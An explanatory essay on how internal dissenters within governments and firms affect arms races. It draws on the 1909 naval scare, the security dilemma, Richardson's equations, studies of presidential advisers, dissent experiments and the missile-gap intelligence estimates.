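# How internal dissent affects arms races in technology

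## Arms races, perceived threats and the people inside who object

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which hostile powers acquire weapons in response to each other. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century, and people now apply it as readily to firms competing over a new technology as to navies. Each side is an organisation whose members disagree, though most accounts treat it as a single actor. Some members object to what their organisation is building, and their objections can slow the race, speed it up, or only change who takes part.

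During the British naval scare of 1909, the government faced internal objectors on both sides. Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, received reports that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts, a powerful new type of battleship, ahead of its published timetable. As Seligmann recounts in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, that timetable gave Germany 13 such ships by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty estimated that early orders would probably raise the total to 17, and possibly to 21, while Britain expected to have 18. Two cabinet ministers, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, thought the alarm was exaggerated and insisted on only four new ships. The Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's board, signed a joint statement that the German acceleration was real and let it be known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. The cabinet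 eventually approved eight ships.

Lloyd George dismissed the reports as contractors' gossip, but they were accurate. In March 1909 Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted to parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships the previous autumn, which he said he had done to get a better price. Yet neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, partly because the makers of the navy's armour plate kept delivering late. The Admiralty knew a great deal about German gun workshops but, on Seligmann's evidence, very little about the armour. So the ministers were roughly right about the danger despite doubting accurate reports, while the admirals, who believed the reports, misjudged it.

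Britain's eight ships were a *threat-driven build-up*, an expansion of weapons or technology that its backers justify mainly by what they believe a rival is doing. *Escalation* is an increase in the speed, scale or riskiness of what competitors build, with each partly responding to the other. A build-up may not lead to escalation, because the rival may ignore it. *Internal dissent* is objection to the build-up by people who work for, or formally advise, the state or firm that is building. *Dovish* dissenters object that their side is building too much or too fast, and *hawkish* dissenters object that it is building too little or too slowly.

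Internal dissenters sometimes push for more weapons. In Britain in 1909, the people threatening to resign wanted more battleships, and they had already won over Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy. Prime Minister Asquith had appointed McKenna largely because he was a known sceptic of naval spending. By early 1909 McKenna was demanding six ships, then eight, and risking his own position to get them.

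### The security dilemma

Governments that want only safety can still end up in an arms race. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described this problem, the *security dilemma*, around 1950, and most later writers start from the account in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority can enforce promises between states, so each must look after itself, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. One of Jervis's examples is the Anglo-German naval rivalry. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Grey was right that the British fleet could not take Berlin, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel it could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

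Jervis explained the logic with two games. In the Stag Hunt, all the hunters eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter would prefer to cooperate, but one who doubts the others will chase the rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by arming whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both arm and end up worse off than if neither had.

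A dissenter's influence depends largely on whether the arms race is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an insider proves to colleagues that the rival means to hold back. In a Stag Hunt, that is enough to justify holding back too, because it is now the best reply. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proof changes nothing, because the best outcome is to arm while the rival doesn't. Doves tend to argue as if they were in a Stag Hunt, and hawks as if they were in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Most real rivalries repeat without a known end, which makes cooperation possible even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument then depends on what each side expects of the other.

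Officials sometimes fail to compare all the options. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, but it left out the case in which neither did. An objector would have changed the analysis just by raising that fourth case.

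Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state with a comfortable margin of safety can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that one surprise could ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Many internal disputes are therefore about the size of that margin, because insiders who agree about the rival's plans can still disagree about whether their own side would be safe if they were wrong. The Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, for instance, held that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while.

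### Does restraint calm a rival or tempt it?

If the doves win the argument at home, the rival's response depends on what kind of rival it is. In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two models that have organised the debate ever since. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them. In the *spiral model*, one side threatens or punishes the other in the mistaken belief that this will improve its behaviour. The other side takes fright and becomes more belligerent. The first concludes that it was too soft and threatens harder, and two states with minor differences move towards war. In the *deterrence model*, one side mistakenly makes concessions. The other takes them for weakness, asks for more, and does not believe the first side when it finally stands firm.

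The spiral and deterrence models imply opposite responses to internal dissent. If the spiral model fits, dovish dissent is safer than hawkish dissent, which feeds the conflict. But if the deterrence model fits, an organisation that listens to its doves makes the conflict they fear more likely.

The handout lists conditions that help to tell the two apart. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival has large aims beyond those it declares, makes illegitimate claims, is strong enough to believe that its threats won the concession, and can use what it gains to gain more. The first two conditions depend partly on how the rival sees itself. A state that is aggressive without knowing it will not take a concession as proof that others recognized its aggression and backed down, so appeasing it may be safer than standing firm. The last condition is a problem for anyone who urges restraint in technology,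 because a lead there often helps to build the next one.

Insiders often cannot tell from a rival's conduct whether it is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that either motive can produce the same hostile acts, and that if behaviour settled the matter, states would recognise the dilemma and deal with it. A state that holds back may induce its rival to do the same, or it may put itself in danger. A central question for Jervis is therefore how others would react, or would have reacted, if the state behaved differently. Answering it requires a *counterfactual*, a reasoned account of what would have happened otherwise, which the people making the decision cannot check at the time.

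Better information does not always help, either. A second handout from MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and separates these from conflicts that come from real competition for security. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, ties the two more closely, treating the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. A dissenter who corrects a misperception removes the cause of the first kind of conflict, but in the second kind both sides may see each other clearly and still be unable to stop. Jervis called the extreme version a "deep" security dilemma, in which each side would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, events outside their control or their own high demands for security prevent the bargain. Dissenters then have no missed opportunities to point to. The Cold War arms race may not fit the theory.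 Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis answered no to the question in his 2001 title, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*

### Voice and exit

The usual terms for what an unhappy member of an organisation can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Voice* means arguing for change from within, and *exit* means leaving. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with James Mattis, the US defence secretary who disagreed profoundly with President Trump's foreign policy for two years and then resigned. People often move from voice to exit, as Mattis did.

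Voice and exit also affect each other. The Sea Lords stayed and argued, and their argument had force because they might all resign together. The government could hardly have told a frightened public that its whole naval board had quit over the number of ships. Objectors who actually resign lose that leverage. They also lose their place in the meetings where the next decision is made, which leaves it to the people who agreed with the last one.

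Hirschman's scheme covers customers as well as members, but employees risk more than customers when they complain, because their employer can sideline or dismiss them. In a race, an employee who leaves may also take their skills to a competitor, or the employer may fill the post within the week. *Replacement* is the extent to which other people, firms or machines do the work that a dissenter refuses. If replacement is complete, exit changes only who builds the weapon.

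### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down action and reaction as a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two sides' levels of arms are x and y, and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The number k is how strongly the first side reacts to the second side's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The numbers a and b stand for fatigue, which is how much the cost of existing arms slows further building. Grievance, g for the first side and h for the second, is a constant push to arm (or, if negative, to disarm) regardless of the rival's arms.

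The levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving for that point gives the steady state:

x* = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl)

y* = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The two sides settle at the balance point if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is greater, the levels move away from that point. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, points out that an arms race can then follow even when g and h are both negative, meaning that both sides are content and neither wants to expand. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h) is really defensiveness (k and l), as in the security dilemma.

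Richardson also remarked that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Dissenters are people who have stopped to think, and they enter the model by changing one of its numbers. The most obvious candidate is k. Imagine planners whose true sensitivity is 0.6 but who overestimate the rival's arms by a third. They behave as if k were 0.8, and an insider who corrects the estimate brings it back to 0.6. (The Admiralty's 17 ships, against the timetable's 13, were an excess of about that size.)

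If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 10, then ab − kl is 0.36, each numerator is 18, and both sides settle at 50. If dissent then cuts k to 0.6, the first side falls to 16/0.52, or about 31, and the second to 18/0.52, or about 35.

The two sides adjust in turns. With the rival still at 50, the first side now wants only 0.6 × 50 + 10 = 40. The rival then wants 0.8 × 40 + 10 = 42, which brings the first side down to about 35, and so on until they settle. Dissent directly produced 10 of the 19 points that the first side cuts. The other 9, and all 15 of the rival's, came from the *rival response*, the change in what the other side builds because this side built less.

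The result depends on why the rival builds. If the second side builds entirely for its own reasons (l = 0 and h = 50), both sides still start at 50, but the same dissent lowers the first side to 40 and leaves the second at 50. The combined total falls by 10 instead of about 35, and the side that listened to its doves ends up 10 behind.

Richardson assumed that k and l are positive. If l is allowed to be negative, the same equations can also describe the rival in the deterrence model, who builds a little more when the other side builds less. The table adds that case, with l = −0.2 and h = 60, and shows the effect of hawkish dissent if it raises k to 0.9.

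| The rival | Start | Doves cut k to 0.6 | Hawks raise k to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts in kind (l = 0.8, h = 10) | 50 and 50 | 31 and 35 | 68 and 64 |
| Builds for its own reasons (l = 0, h = 50) | 50 and 50 | 40 and 50 | 55 and 50 |
| Exploits restraint (l = −0.2, h = 60) | 50 and 50 | 41 and 52 | 54 and 49 |

The hawks do real damage only in the top row, where a small push raises both sides by 14 points or more and gives the hawks' side a lead of about 4. They are right in the bottom row, because their build-up makes the rival ease off slightly. The doves' approach leaves their side behind in every row, even against a rival that reacts in kind, where the gap is small. The "Start" column should worry an adviser most, because all three rivals begin at 50 and nobody can tell them apart by counting.

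Richardson's own evidence had this problem. He plotted the yearly increase in the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary against their total, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The points fell almost exactly on a line, with a slope implying that reaction outweighed fatigue. But there were only four points, and, as Smith points out, the same accelerating growth would appear if each country were arming for purely domestic reasons, or if both sides were responding to a third country. Later statistical work has found only limited support for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern appeared to break down at about the time both went nuclear.

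Some scholars reject the action-reaction account. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who thought it dubious at best and saw armament as the product of each country's internal imperatives. Some sign of such internal pressures appears even in 1909. One of the people who told the Admiralty that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding managed a British ordnance works and stood to profit if the navy became alarmed. The navy's Controller noted that he would like to hear about the expansion from someone unprejudiced.

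### Two questions, and what the equations leave out

Any case of internal dissent therefore raises the questions of whether it changed its own side's decision and whether the rival responded. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. In the equations, the first question is whether k (or a, or g) changed, and the second is about l. The doves of 1909 did not change their government's decision, so their defeat cannot show how Germany would have responded to a programme of four ships.

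A "no" to the second question can mean either that the rival is building as fast as it can regardless, or that it is hardly building at all. The essay *Are you really in a race?* collects examples of the latter. Germany decided against a full atomic bomb project in 1942, while American scientists were working in fear of one. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones, after years of warnings that the Soviets were pulling far ahead. In both cases, restraint by the United States would have done little to slow its rival, because the rival was building so little, and would not have left the country dangerously behind.

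The model helps keep these questions separate, but it would be a poor guide to any actual race because it gives no advantage for coming first. In the model, arms accumulate smoothly, and having 40 against a rival's 50 is only a little worse than being level. In an actual race, the first side to get a decisive weapon might be able to dictate terms. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that when new military technology brings increasing returns, there can be more than one level of arms at which a race settles, and an agreement might move both sides from a high level to a low one. In such a race, a brief, well-timed objection could matter more than a steady one.

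The equations also leave out secrecy. In them, each side reacts to what the other actually has, while the British cabinet in 1909 was reacting to an estimate, and most of the quarrel was about whether to believe it. The equations leave out accidents as well, because the levels x and y measure how much each side has built but not how carefully. Two sides at 31 and 35 could be in more danger than two at 50 if they built in a hurry and skipped the tests.

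Races between firms differ from races between states in ways that can make restraint easier or harder. Firms, unlike states, have a government above them that can bind all the competitors in its territory at once, so dissenters can seek a rule for everyone instead of restraint by their employer alone. But competition law may stop firms from agreeing among themselves to slow down. A firm that loses faces lost customers or bankruptcy, which are much milder than conquest, and by Jervis's reasoning this ought to make restraint easier. However, a better product brings in revenue and investors, which battleships do not, so the fatigue that slows a state's build-up may be weak or even reversed in a firm. Staff can also move between competitors far more easily than naval officers can change navies.

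A technology race usually involves more than two firms. With three parties, Smith notes, every pair taken alone can be stable while the three together are not. One company's restraint might calm a second while a third ignores it. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are also based in countries that regard one another as rivals. An employee who persuades one of them to slow down has to consider how both a competitor across town and a government abroad will respond.

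## How researchers judge whether dissent made a difference

The usual evidence that a dissenter slowed an arms race is that an insider objected and the programme later shrank. But a budget crisis, a failed test or a change of minister could also have caused the cut. To tell these causes apart, researchers trace decisions through archives, construct counterfactuals, compare similar cases, analyse large collections of meeting records and run experiments on groups. Most of their evidence concerns whether dissent changed decisions on the dissenter's own side. The rival's response is harder to study because the papers that would explain it are usually in another country's archives.

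### Following the objection through the archives

*Process tracing* means reconstructing a single case step by step to find out what caused what. According to the social scientist James Mahoney, it can help to establish that an event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. With dissent, the event and the outcome are usually easy to document because the memorandum and the decision are both on file. The causal link is harder to establish, because the historian has to find out who read the memorandum, when they read it, and what they changed next.

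Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, set out four standard tests for such evidence. A *hoop test* is a condition that an explanation must meet to stay in contention. If a minister approved a missile on Monday and the objection reached him on Thursday, the objection did not shape the approval. If it arrived in time, the claim of influence survives, but it is no closer to proof. (Even this test can mislead. A minister who expects his admirals to object may trim the plan in advance, and then the file contains no objection at all.)

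In a *smoking-gun test*, researchers look for evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as a draft on which the minister cut the order and wrote the dissenter's reasoning in the margin. Finding such a draft strongly supports the claim. Failing to find one weakens the claim but doesn't rule it out, as BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, explains. *Straw-in-the-wind* evidence favors one explanation but isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The fourth test, which Collier calls *doubly decisive*, would confirm one explanation and rule out the others, but researchers rarely have evidence that good. Mahoney adds that doubt about the facts can reduce the stronger tests to straw-in-the-wind tests. For instance, a memorandum can no longer be used to rule out an explanation if its date is uncertain.

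The Sea Lords threatened to resign in 1909, before the cabinet settled on eight battleships. The claim that their threat influenced the decision therefore passes a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible. The decision to build eight ships is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence for the claim, because a frightened public was also demanding them. "Smoking gun" evidence would be a note from that spring in which a minister admitted that the threatened resignations had changed his mind.

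Archives often omit the views of people who were not at the meetings. Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed a larger war in Vietnam in 1965, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by excluding him from the discussions (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*). Anyone who read only the minutes of the later meetings would not know that Humphrey had objected.

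Tracing a rival's response requires even more documents. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) used sources from six countries to study India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965. They showed how a government's own institutions can degrade a message before the other side receives it. Doves may therefore persuade their own government to show restraint but have no effect on the rival, because it never learns of that restraint.

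### What would have happened otherwise

To claim that dissent mattered is to claim that events would have gone differently without it. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. The naval scare is a convenient case for testing them, by asking what would have happened if Lloyd George and Churchill had won and Britain had ordered only four ships.

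Researchers should first state exactly what changes in their counterfactual and what they think would follow. "If the doves had won" could mean that Britain ordered four ships in one year or that it kept a smaller navy permanently. The assumptions must also be compatible with each other. A cabinet that ordered four ships might have lost its whole naval board and then perhaps its majority, and a new government might have ordered eight. Assuming that Britain builds four ships and nothing else changes therefore leaves out the most likely next step.

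A good counterfactual also changes as little history as possible. This one does well, since two senior ministers did insist on four ships. It should fit established theory and known statistical patterns, but here the spiral and deterrence models predict opposite German responses, and the statistical work on arms races is too weak to choose between them. Lastly, the argument should imply something researchers can check. If British restraint would have slowed German building, researchers should find that Tirpitz's planners used British numbers to set their own. If the planners worried only about their budget and keeping the shipyards busy, the doves' case is weaker.

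A counterfactual can meet all six criteria and still be wrong. Writers also tend to alter a moment in history that suits their view. Giving a range of outcomes partly addresses these problems. The physicist Herbert York, for example, described both a likely and a worst plausible result of delaying the American hydrogen bomb, and forecasters who model delays to AI development run simulations under many assumptions.

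### Comparing similar cases

Researchers can also compare two real cases instead of imagining how one would have gone without the dissent. Ideally, the cases differ only in the dissent. John Burke and Fred Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989) compared President Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to intervene in Vietnam with President Johnson's decision in 1965 to fight there. The two presidents faced a similar question about the same country but organised their advisers very differently.

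But much else had changed between 1954 and 1965. In 1954 the French were losing a colonial war, and by 1965 the United States had spent years supporting a government in Saigon. The presidents were also different. With only two cases and this many differences, a researcher cannot isolate the effect of the advice, although the comparison may suggest what to look for in the archives. A better comparison would keep the same president and vary the advisers across many decisions.

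### Advisers in 2,685 meetings

Jost and colleagues did this for eight American presidents, from Truman to Reagan. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 at which a president discussed foreign policy with advisers. About 29 per cent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for such decisions, and the rest were informal. They divided the records into 104,504 uninterrupted turns of speech by 1,134 people.

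The researchers then had to measure how hawkish each person was without using that person's recommendations, because using them would have made the argument circular. They turned to Cold War surveys of American foreign-policy elites, with 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. They fitted a statistical model of how the answers varied with party, education, decade of birth, military service and similar facts, then used it to estimate a score for everyone in the meetings. Admiral Arthur Radford, Eisenhower's senior military adviser, scored 0.72 and Vice President Richard Nixon 0.42.

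Coders identified 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Substantive decisions could include raising military spending or speeding up weapons tests, so the data cover some threat-driven build-ups, but these are mixed in with blockades, public statements and many other decisions.

In a sample of 425 meetings, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflictual policies than those at the 20th. Meetings in which hawkish advisers did more of the talking also produced more conflictual decisions. The table shows the predicted number of such decisions per meeting as each measure rises from its lowest to its highest value, with the others held constant.

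| Measure of hawkishness | At its lowest | At its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone who spoke | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Advisers only, weighted by how often each spoke | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The weighted figure for advisers triples, while the president's own hawkishness makes almost no difference. The finding about presidents is weak because it is based on only eight presidents.

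A single objector could move a meeting only part of the way from one extreme to the other. If someone with Nixon's score replaced someone with Radford's and did a tenth of the advisers' talking, the weighted average would fall by 0.03. If the relationship is causal, the study's main estimate implies that this would lead to about 9 per cent fewer conflictual decisions, or one fewer in every 44 meetings. If the newcomer did a quarter of the talking, the reduction would be about 20 per cent. On these estimates, one dovish adviser has a modest effect unless the others let that person do much of the talking.

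Jost and colleagues found between 5.6 and 27 times as much variation in advisers' hawkishness within administrations as between them. This is hard to square with the objection that hawkish presidents simply hire hawks, so that advisers only reflect the president's views. Presidents might also invite hawks to meetings where they already plan to be tough, so the researchers controlled for the agenda. In a separate test that left out the meetings, they found that over 501 months the United States entered more militarised disputes when its senior advisers were more hawkish. These checks make it more plausible that advisers influenced decisions, but advisers were not randomly assigned, and a president's unrecorded intentions could still explain part of the pattern.

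The sample is also incomplete, covering 81 per cent of the National Security Council's meetings in the period by the team's estimate. Of the decisions about adversaries, 44 per cent come from the administration of Eisenhower, who liked formal meetings more than most presidents did. The scores are also based only on people's backgrounds, so a general who had turned against nuclear weapons would still have counted as a typical general.

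The study's main results concern advisers' dispositions, not their objections, and an adviser can raise a meeting's average by agreeing with everyone else. The study cannot distinguish a president who changed his mind after an argument from one who had no view until his advisers supplied it. It also covers only the American decision, so it does not show whether Moscow built less when Washington's doves prevailed. Research on these records has continued, and *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, 2026) describes data from nearly 700,000 pages.

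### Do groups correct their members' biases?

Many people expect a group to catch errors that a lone leader would miss. Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), using three large experiments on biases that push individuals towards conflict. The biases were *reactive devaluation* (thinking worse of a proposal because an adversary made it), the tendency to assume that an adversary did harm on purpose, and the willingness to gamble when every option involves a loss.

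Researchers compared decisions made by individuals with decisions made by groups, some organised as equals and others as a hierarchy. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, and neither structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and marginally more likely to end in disagreement.

Carly Wayne, one of the four researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups are no panacea and may lead policy in hawkish directions as readily as individuals do. Applying the result to the war in Ukraine, Kertzer said Vladimir Putin might be more willing to take military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that consulting a group would probably not restrain him.

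This result is consistent with the evidence from the American meetings, although the two may appear to conflict. Groups seem to pass on their members' leanings instead of cancelling them out, so it matters a great deal who takes part, and simply adding more people does not help. If every adviser is inclined to distrust a rival's offer, more discussion gives nobody a reason to object to that distrust. However, experimental subjects do not have a minister's experience or a political career to lose, so the size of any effect could differ in a real cabinet.

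### Genuine objectors and appointed ones

An organisation without a dissenter can appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone asked to argue against the favoured plan. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed, and described two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had secretly scripted all the messages that seemed to come from the other group members. Some participants saw only agreement, while others saw one person argue for high compensation, apparently either from conviction or because the experimenter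 had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The group discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The other members either did not know what the advocate believed, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she agreed with it. What they knew made no difference. Only genuine dissent led people to propose more and better solutions, and even an advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere lost this advantage because someone had given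 her the role.

These experiments measured what people thought and how many solutions they proposed, not whether groups made better choices. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and caution is sensible in this field. Protzko and Schooler (2020) describe a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and reproduced only about a third of the results, although researchers dispute what that implies about the true replication rate.

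Related work supports Nemeth in part. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, varying whether the members initially agreed or included a real minority, and whether the group used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their views. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002) found that a dissenting minority led groups to use more of the facts that only some members knew. Their decisions improved less consistently, and groups did better when every member began with a different preference.

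Appointed critics can still help, though. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Charles Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people with no critic. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied a kind of escalation that doesn't require a rival, which is putting more money into a failing choice. Groups of three did this less when they contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. One reading is that a formal role helps a genuine objector get a hearing but is a poor substitute for genuine disagreement.

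Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined the findings of 78 articles on disagreement among top managers about strategy. On average, such disagreement was associated with worse relationships, poorer exchange of information and worse results for the firm. De Dreu and Weingart also report that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. This may apply to disputes over weapons or risky products, because the people who oppose them often feel strongly.

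Samba and colleagues' result calls for caution, though, because poor performance may cause some of the dissent. Managers of a struggling firm have more to argue about. The measure of success also favours the majority, since staff may be right to persuade a firm to delay a dangerous product even if the delay lowers its profits.

### Which dissenters people remember

When Jost and colleagues coded a sample of 258 meetings by hand, they found some form of debate in 64 per cent of them, and 15 per cent of what advisers said expressed disagreement. Hardly any of those exchanges are famous. Dissenters become famous by resigning, being punished or predicting a disaster that then happens. When an adviser quietly talks a minister out of pursuing a weapon, there is often no record of it. Lists of well-known cases therefore omit many successes and many ordinary failures, and it is hard to tell which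 they omit more often.

Memoirs also distort the record, because their writers know how things turned out. In *The World Crisis* (1923), Churchill wrote that he and Lloyd George had been right about the ships in a narrow sense but wrong about the deeper course of events. By then he had run the Admiralty and fought Germany, and by writing this he could claim both good judgement in 1909 and proper respect for the danger. A note written at the time is usually better evidence than a memoir, and an opponent's grudging admission is better than either.

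Because leaders choose their advisers, both agreement and dissent among those advisers can mislead researchers. A leader who hires only sympathisers will seem to follow advice while doing what he always intended. A leader may also keep what political scientists call a "domesticated dissenter", someone invited to object so that a settled decision looks debated. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, stress that leaders design their decision-making partly to control how much influence advisers have. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, similarly ties officials' influence to how centralised the process is and how leaders select them. Evidence that someone objected in a meeting therefore doesn't establish that the objection could have changed the decision.

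Some claims of influence are also impossible to refute. The Catholic Church heard the writer Christopher Hitchens argue against making Mother Teresa a saint, and decided that his case was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism improved the Church's scrutiny anyway. She may be right, but if dissent counts as influential whether or not it changes the decision, no evidence could count against the claim that it had influence.

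### A checklist for any case

The table lists evidence to look for in a particular case. Researchers can rule out influence if they can prove that the decision-makers neither knew of an objection nor expected it. The other evidence makes influence more or less likely. The last two rows concern the race as a whole.

| Question | Evidence for influence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Did the objection arrive in time? | Decision-makers read it, or plainly expected it, before deciding | They had already decided, or never knew of it |
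| What changed next? | They altered a draft, budget or order soon afterwards | They approved the plan as it stood |
| What reasons did they give in private? | They repeated the dissenter's particular argument | They cited cost, a failed test or outside pressure |
| Who credits the dissenter? | Opponents or note-takers, at the time | Only the dissenter, years later |
| What happened in similar cases without dissent? | The programmes went ahead | The programmes stopped too |
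| Did the work stop? | Nobody else took it up | Another team or firm did it instead |
| Did the rival respond? | The rival's planners linked their own choices to the change | The rival kept to its earlier schedule |

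## Challenging the estimate of what the rival is doing

The case for a threat-driven build-up depends on an estimate of how much the rival is building, and an insider who thinks the estimate is wrong can challenge it. This is a mild form of dissent, because the insider can accept that the country should match its rival and dispute only the estimate. The best-documented case is the *missile gap*, the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

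### How fragments become a programme

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates. CIA staff drafted these, and the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the armed services and other bodies approved them. A chief who disagreed could add a footnote with his own figure.

The reasoning in the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, is unusually easy to follow. The agencies had confirmed no launch sites away from the Soviet test range, though they thought they had reasonably good evidence of two to four. They inferred 10 to 15 sites with 50 to 100 launchers from the pace of Soviet testing and a judgement about how much they had probably missed. The true number of launchers was four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

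Defence planners used figures like these to work out how many American bombers and missiles would survive an attack of that size, then asked for enough new ones to cover the expected losses. An insider could dispute the evidence for a site, the allowance for missed sites, the calculation of losses, or the idea that more missiles were the right answer. The missile gap dispute was mostly about the allowance for missed sites and about what Soviet leaders wanted.

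### Why the figures ran high

Soviet secrecy left the analysts with very little evidence. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, reviewed the episode in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that estimators had refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as a sign that no missiles had been deployed. That was reasonable while American aircraft had photographed only part of the country, but it meant that failing to find missiles could hardly ever lower the estimate. In a February 1961 note in the same file, Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, said the evidence on deployment was very poor. His staff would rather have given no numbers, but they gave them because the threat was too important to leave out.

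Planners also add safety margins to their estimates. As US defence secretary, Robert McNamara (1967) said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". Each margin may be reasonable on its own, but margins compound. If an analyst, a committee and a planning office each add a quarter to the figure they receive, an estimate of 100 missiles becomes 195.

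The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest figures for later years, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 and concluded that the footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The officers whose figures were closest to the truth therefore had a motive too, so nobody could have found the right number just by discounting the interested parties.

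The pattern recurred in the 1960s, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted a missile defence system. They cited a Soviet system called Tallinn, whose purpose American analysts could not at first determine. According to the US State Department's history of the period, better information later showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to American missiles.

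During the missile gap, British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made more accurate ICBM estimates. Different assumptions therefore probably explain a good part of the American error. However, the British did poorly on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better at the job.

### The missile gap in numbers

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a missile gap. In December the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

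In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers advising the CIA, knew of 10 Soviet ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15 more. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace and had no crash programme. Even so, it kept most of the programme's supposed size, allowing for as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

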